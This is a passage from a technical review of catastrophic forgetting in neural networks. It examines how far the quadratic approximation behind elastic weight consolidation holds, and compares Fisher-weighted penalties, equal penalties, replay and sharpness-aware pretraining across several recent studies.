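The Fisher estimator could make this worse, since importances based on the true labels shrink as the fit improves. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports an extreme case in which importances from a converged model made the penalty only about a ten-thousandth of the data loss. The paper's remedy was to compute them at epoch 10, before convergence. Using a larger λ or labels drawn from the model would fit the theory better, because the theory expands the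 loss around the final solution.

The output layer does not explain the weak results. Split CIFAR had separate output layers, a setup in which EWC usually scores well, and the permuted tasks all use the same ten labels.

### Measuring how far the quadratic reaches

Yin and colleagues did not measure ε, ρ or the distances in their networks. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, tested the expansion directly on five rotated MNIST tasks. Their network had three hidden layers of 50 units, small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained it at two learning rates, for the same number of epochs, and compared the predicted rise in the old losses with the actual one:

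| | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the old solution | 1.23 | 8.19 |
| Actual rise in loss | 0.30 | 2.26 |
| Average error, slope and curvature | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| Average error, curvature only | 0.26 | 1.49 |

The full expansion was wrong by half of the average rise in loss at the shorter distance and by about two thirds at the longer one, so the quadratic was a rough forecast even with an exact Hessian and a short move. The distance from the old solution was 6.7 times as long at the higher learning rate. In a fixed quadratic bowl, moving that much further in the same direction would make the rise 44 times as large, but the actual rise was only 7.5 times as large.

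At the low learning rate, leaving out the slope increased the error from 0.15 to 0.26, almost as high as the error from predicting no change. Small steps keep the parameters near the old solution, but in a fixed number of epochs they may also leave training on the old task unfinished. EWC drops the slope, so staying closer to the old solution doesn't necessarily make its penalty more accurate.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also tried an optimiser that removes from each update any movement along the steepest directions of the old tasks' Hessians. At a learning rate of 0.01, it forgot roughly as much as plain gradient descent, even though it took those directions from the full Hessians and not just their diagonals. At 0.00001, it did as well as Gradient Projection Memory, which kept forgetting low at both learning rates. Gradient Projection Memory blocks changes that would affect stored activations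 from old tasks, and it doesn't depend on curvature measured at the old solution.

In larger networks trained with small steps, blocking a few directions was enough to reduce forgetting. On Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, blocking 20 directions per old task reduced the average loss of accuracy from 29 to 16 points in a ResNet-18 and from 25 to 11 in a vision transformer. The standard deviations between runs were large, at 11 to 14 points.

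Computing a full Hessian was impractical for these networks, so Lanzillotta and colleagues tested how far the local approximation holds by moving the parameters a set distance along the steepest directions and along random ones. The steep directions raised the loss more near the solution, but this difference disappeared far enough away. The distance at which it disappeared was stable across tasks and grew with network size. They take this as evidence that quadratic models work reasonably far from the solution. But the test only shows which directions raise the loss more, and the loss can stop being quadratic well before the steep directions lose their lead.

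### Does fine-tuning stay close enough?

Fine-tuning a pretrained model is sequential learning with a very large first task. It usually uses much less data than pretraining and a low learning rate, so the parameters might stay where the quadratic approximation is accurate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) assumes this and estimates forgetting from the second-order expansion, with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian.

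Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained language models with 60 million parameters on 12 to 192 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on code. For each run, they compared the actual loss on pretraining data with the forecast ½δᵀHδ, where δ was the change in the parameters.

The forecast was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but got worse with higher rates and with more pretraining. When it was wrong, it was usually too high, whereas in the cubic example above it was too low. In those cases, an exact quadratic penalty would restrict the parameters more than necessary. This test used the full Hessian, so a diagonal penalty could still be too weak along some directions.

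So fine-tuning can keep the move short enough, but pretraining alone doesn't ensure it. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the same measurement could give a different result in a model with billions of parameters.

The rise in the old loss depends on the squared distance and on the curvature along the path, so flattening the loss before fine-tuning should help as well. Watts and colleagues did this with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current parameters. SAM cut the rise in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 0.1 at the same fine-tuning loss on code. They attribute this improvement to the lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction.

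They also used SAM on a billion-parameter model, for a final 50 billion tokens of training. This reduced forgetting by 31% when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, but did not reduce it when the model was fine-tuned on music data. When combined with EWC, pretraining the 60-million-parameter models with SAM gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than pretraining them with the usual AdamW optimiser. The best λ was 10,000, out of five values from 1,000 to 100,000.

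Curvature may not be the whole explanation for why some pretrained models forget more. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW as pretraining optimisers in models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models gave a better balance after fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is based on how far the correct answer's score is above the others, relative to the spread of the wrong answers' scores, and doesn't involve the Hessian.

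### Fisher weights, equal weights and replay

If the parameters move too far for the quadratic approximation to hold, carefully chosen importances may have little advantage over penalizing all parameters equally. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. One task was to tell vehicles from reptiles, and the other was to name the ten classes within those groups. Each task had its own output layer and was trained for 50 epochs on 250 images per class.

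Without a penalty, learning the ten classes after the two groups raised accuracy on the two groups by 2.5 points, while the reverse order lowered accuracy on the ten classes by 6.6 points. Neither penalty changed these outcomes much. A strong penalty applied equally to all parameters made the second task harder to learn without improving retention of the first, and EWC gave similar results for every λ from 0.01 to 10.

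Alyamac and colleagues see this stability as an advantage of Fisher weighting. But the EWC penalty could equally have been too weak to have any effect, because they used the empirical Fisher after 50 epochs on only 2,500 images. The experiment used a single random seed and there was little forgetting to prevent, so it can't settle the question. The stronger evidence for unequal weights is still the result described earlier, where Benzing and *Fishers for Free?* both found an equal penalty clearly worse.

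Replay avoids both terms in the bound by computing the old loss at the current parameters. Its own error comes from using a small sample of the old data, which the network may also memorise. *MSSR* (2026), a paper on replay for language models, argues that replay is more practical than penalties, which need reliable importances for billions of weights.

Replay does not remove forgetting altogether. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that, even with 1% of pretraining data mixed in, forgetting was worse in smaller language models and with larger fine-tuning sets, which ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. The paper attributes this to limited capacity, though longer fine-tuning could also move the parameters further.

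Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani (2026), in *SLE-FNO*, compared EWC with replay in a network that predicts the stress blood flow exerts on an aneurysm wall. The network learned from 160 simulations, then from three new sets of conditions with eight training simulations each. Replay and methods that add or reserve parameters for new tasks retained the old predictions best, ahead of EWC. The study did not include an equal penalty, and Alyamac and colleagues did not include replay, so neither study compares all three methods.

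Replay and EWC can also work together. *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) tested replay, EWC and the two combined on a pretrained model of the forces between atoms. All three kept the loss on the original data lower than unprotected fine-tuning did.

EWC can work in a pretrained model. In the GPT-2 Large experiment described earlier, raising λ turned forgetting into a gain on old domains, even though the importances were estimated from only 64 sequences per domain. But *GAIN*'s method, which rescales existing weights, did better than the strongest EWC setting on both old and new domains, with less than a third as many trainable parameters.

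An experiment with brain scans gave the opposite result. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks to reconstruct scans, then adapted them in turn to healthy ageing, neurodegeneration, psychiatric and developmental conditions, and tumours. They measured forgetting by the drop in signal-to-noise ratio, which compares scans point by point. With one type of image at a time, the ratio fell by 10.2 decibels with EWC, 5.9 with no protection, and only 0.03 with a method that froze important parts of the network.

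If the penalty had only been too weak, EWC would have matched unprotected training, so something else must have gone wrong. The penalty may have been too strong for the learning rate. The choice of measure may also matter, because the networks trained on a different one, structural similarity, on which EWC and unprotected training ended within 0.02 of each other. Importances computed from one loss don't necessarily protect performance on another, even if the quadratic is accurate.
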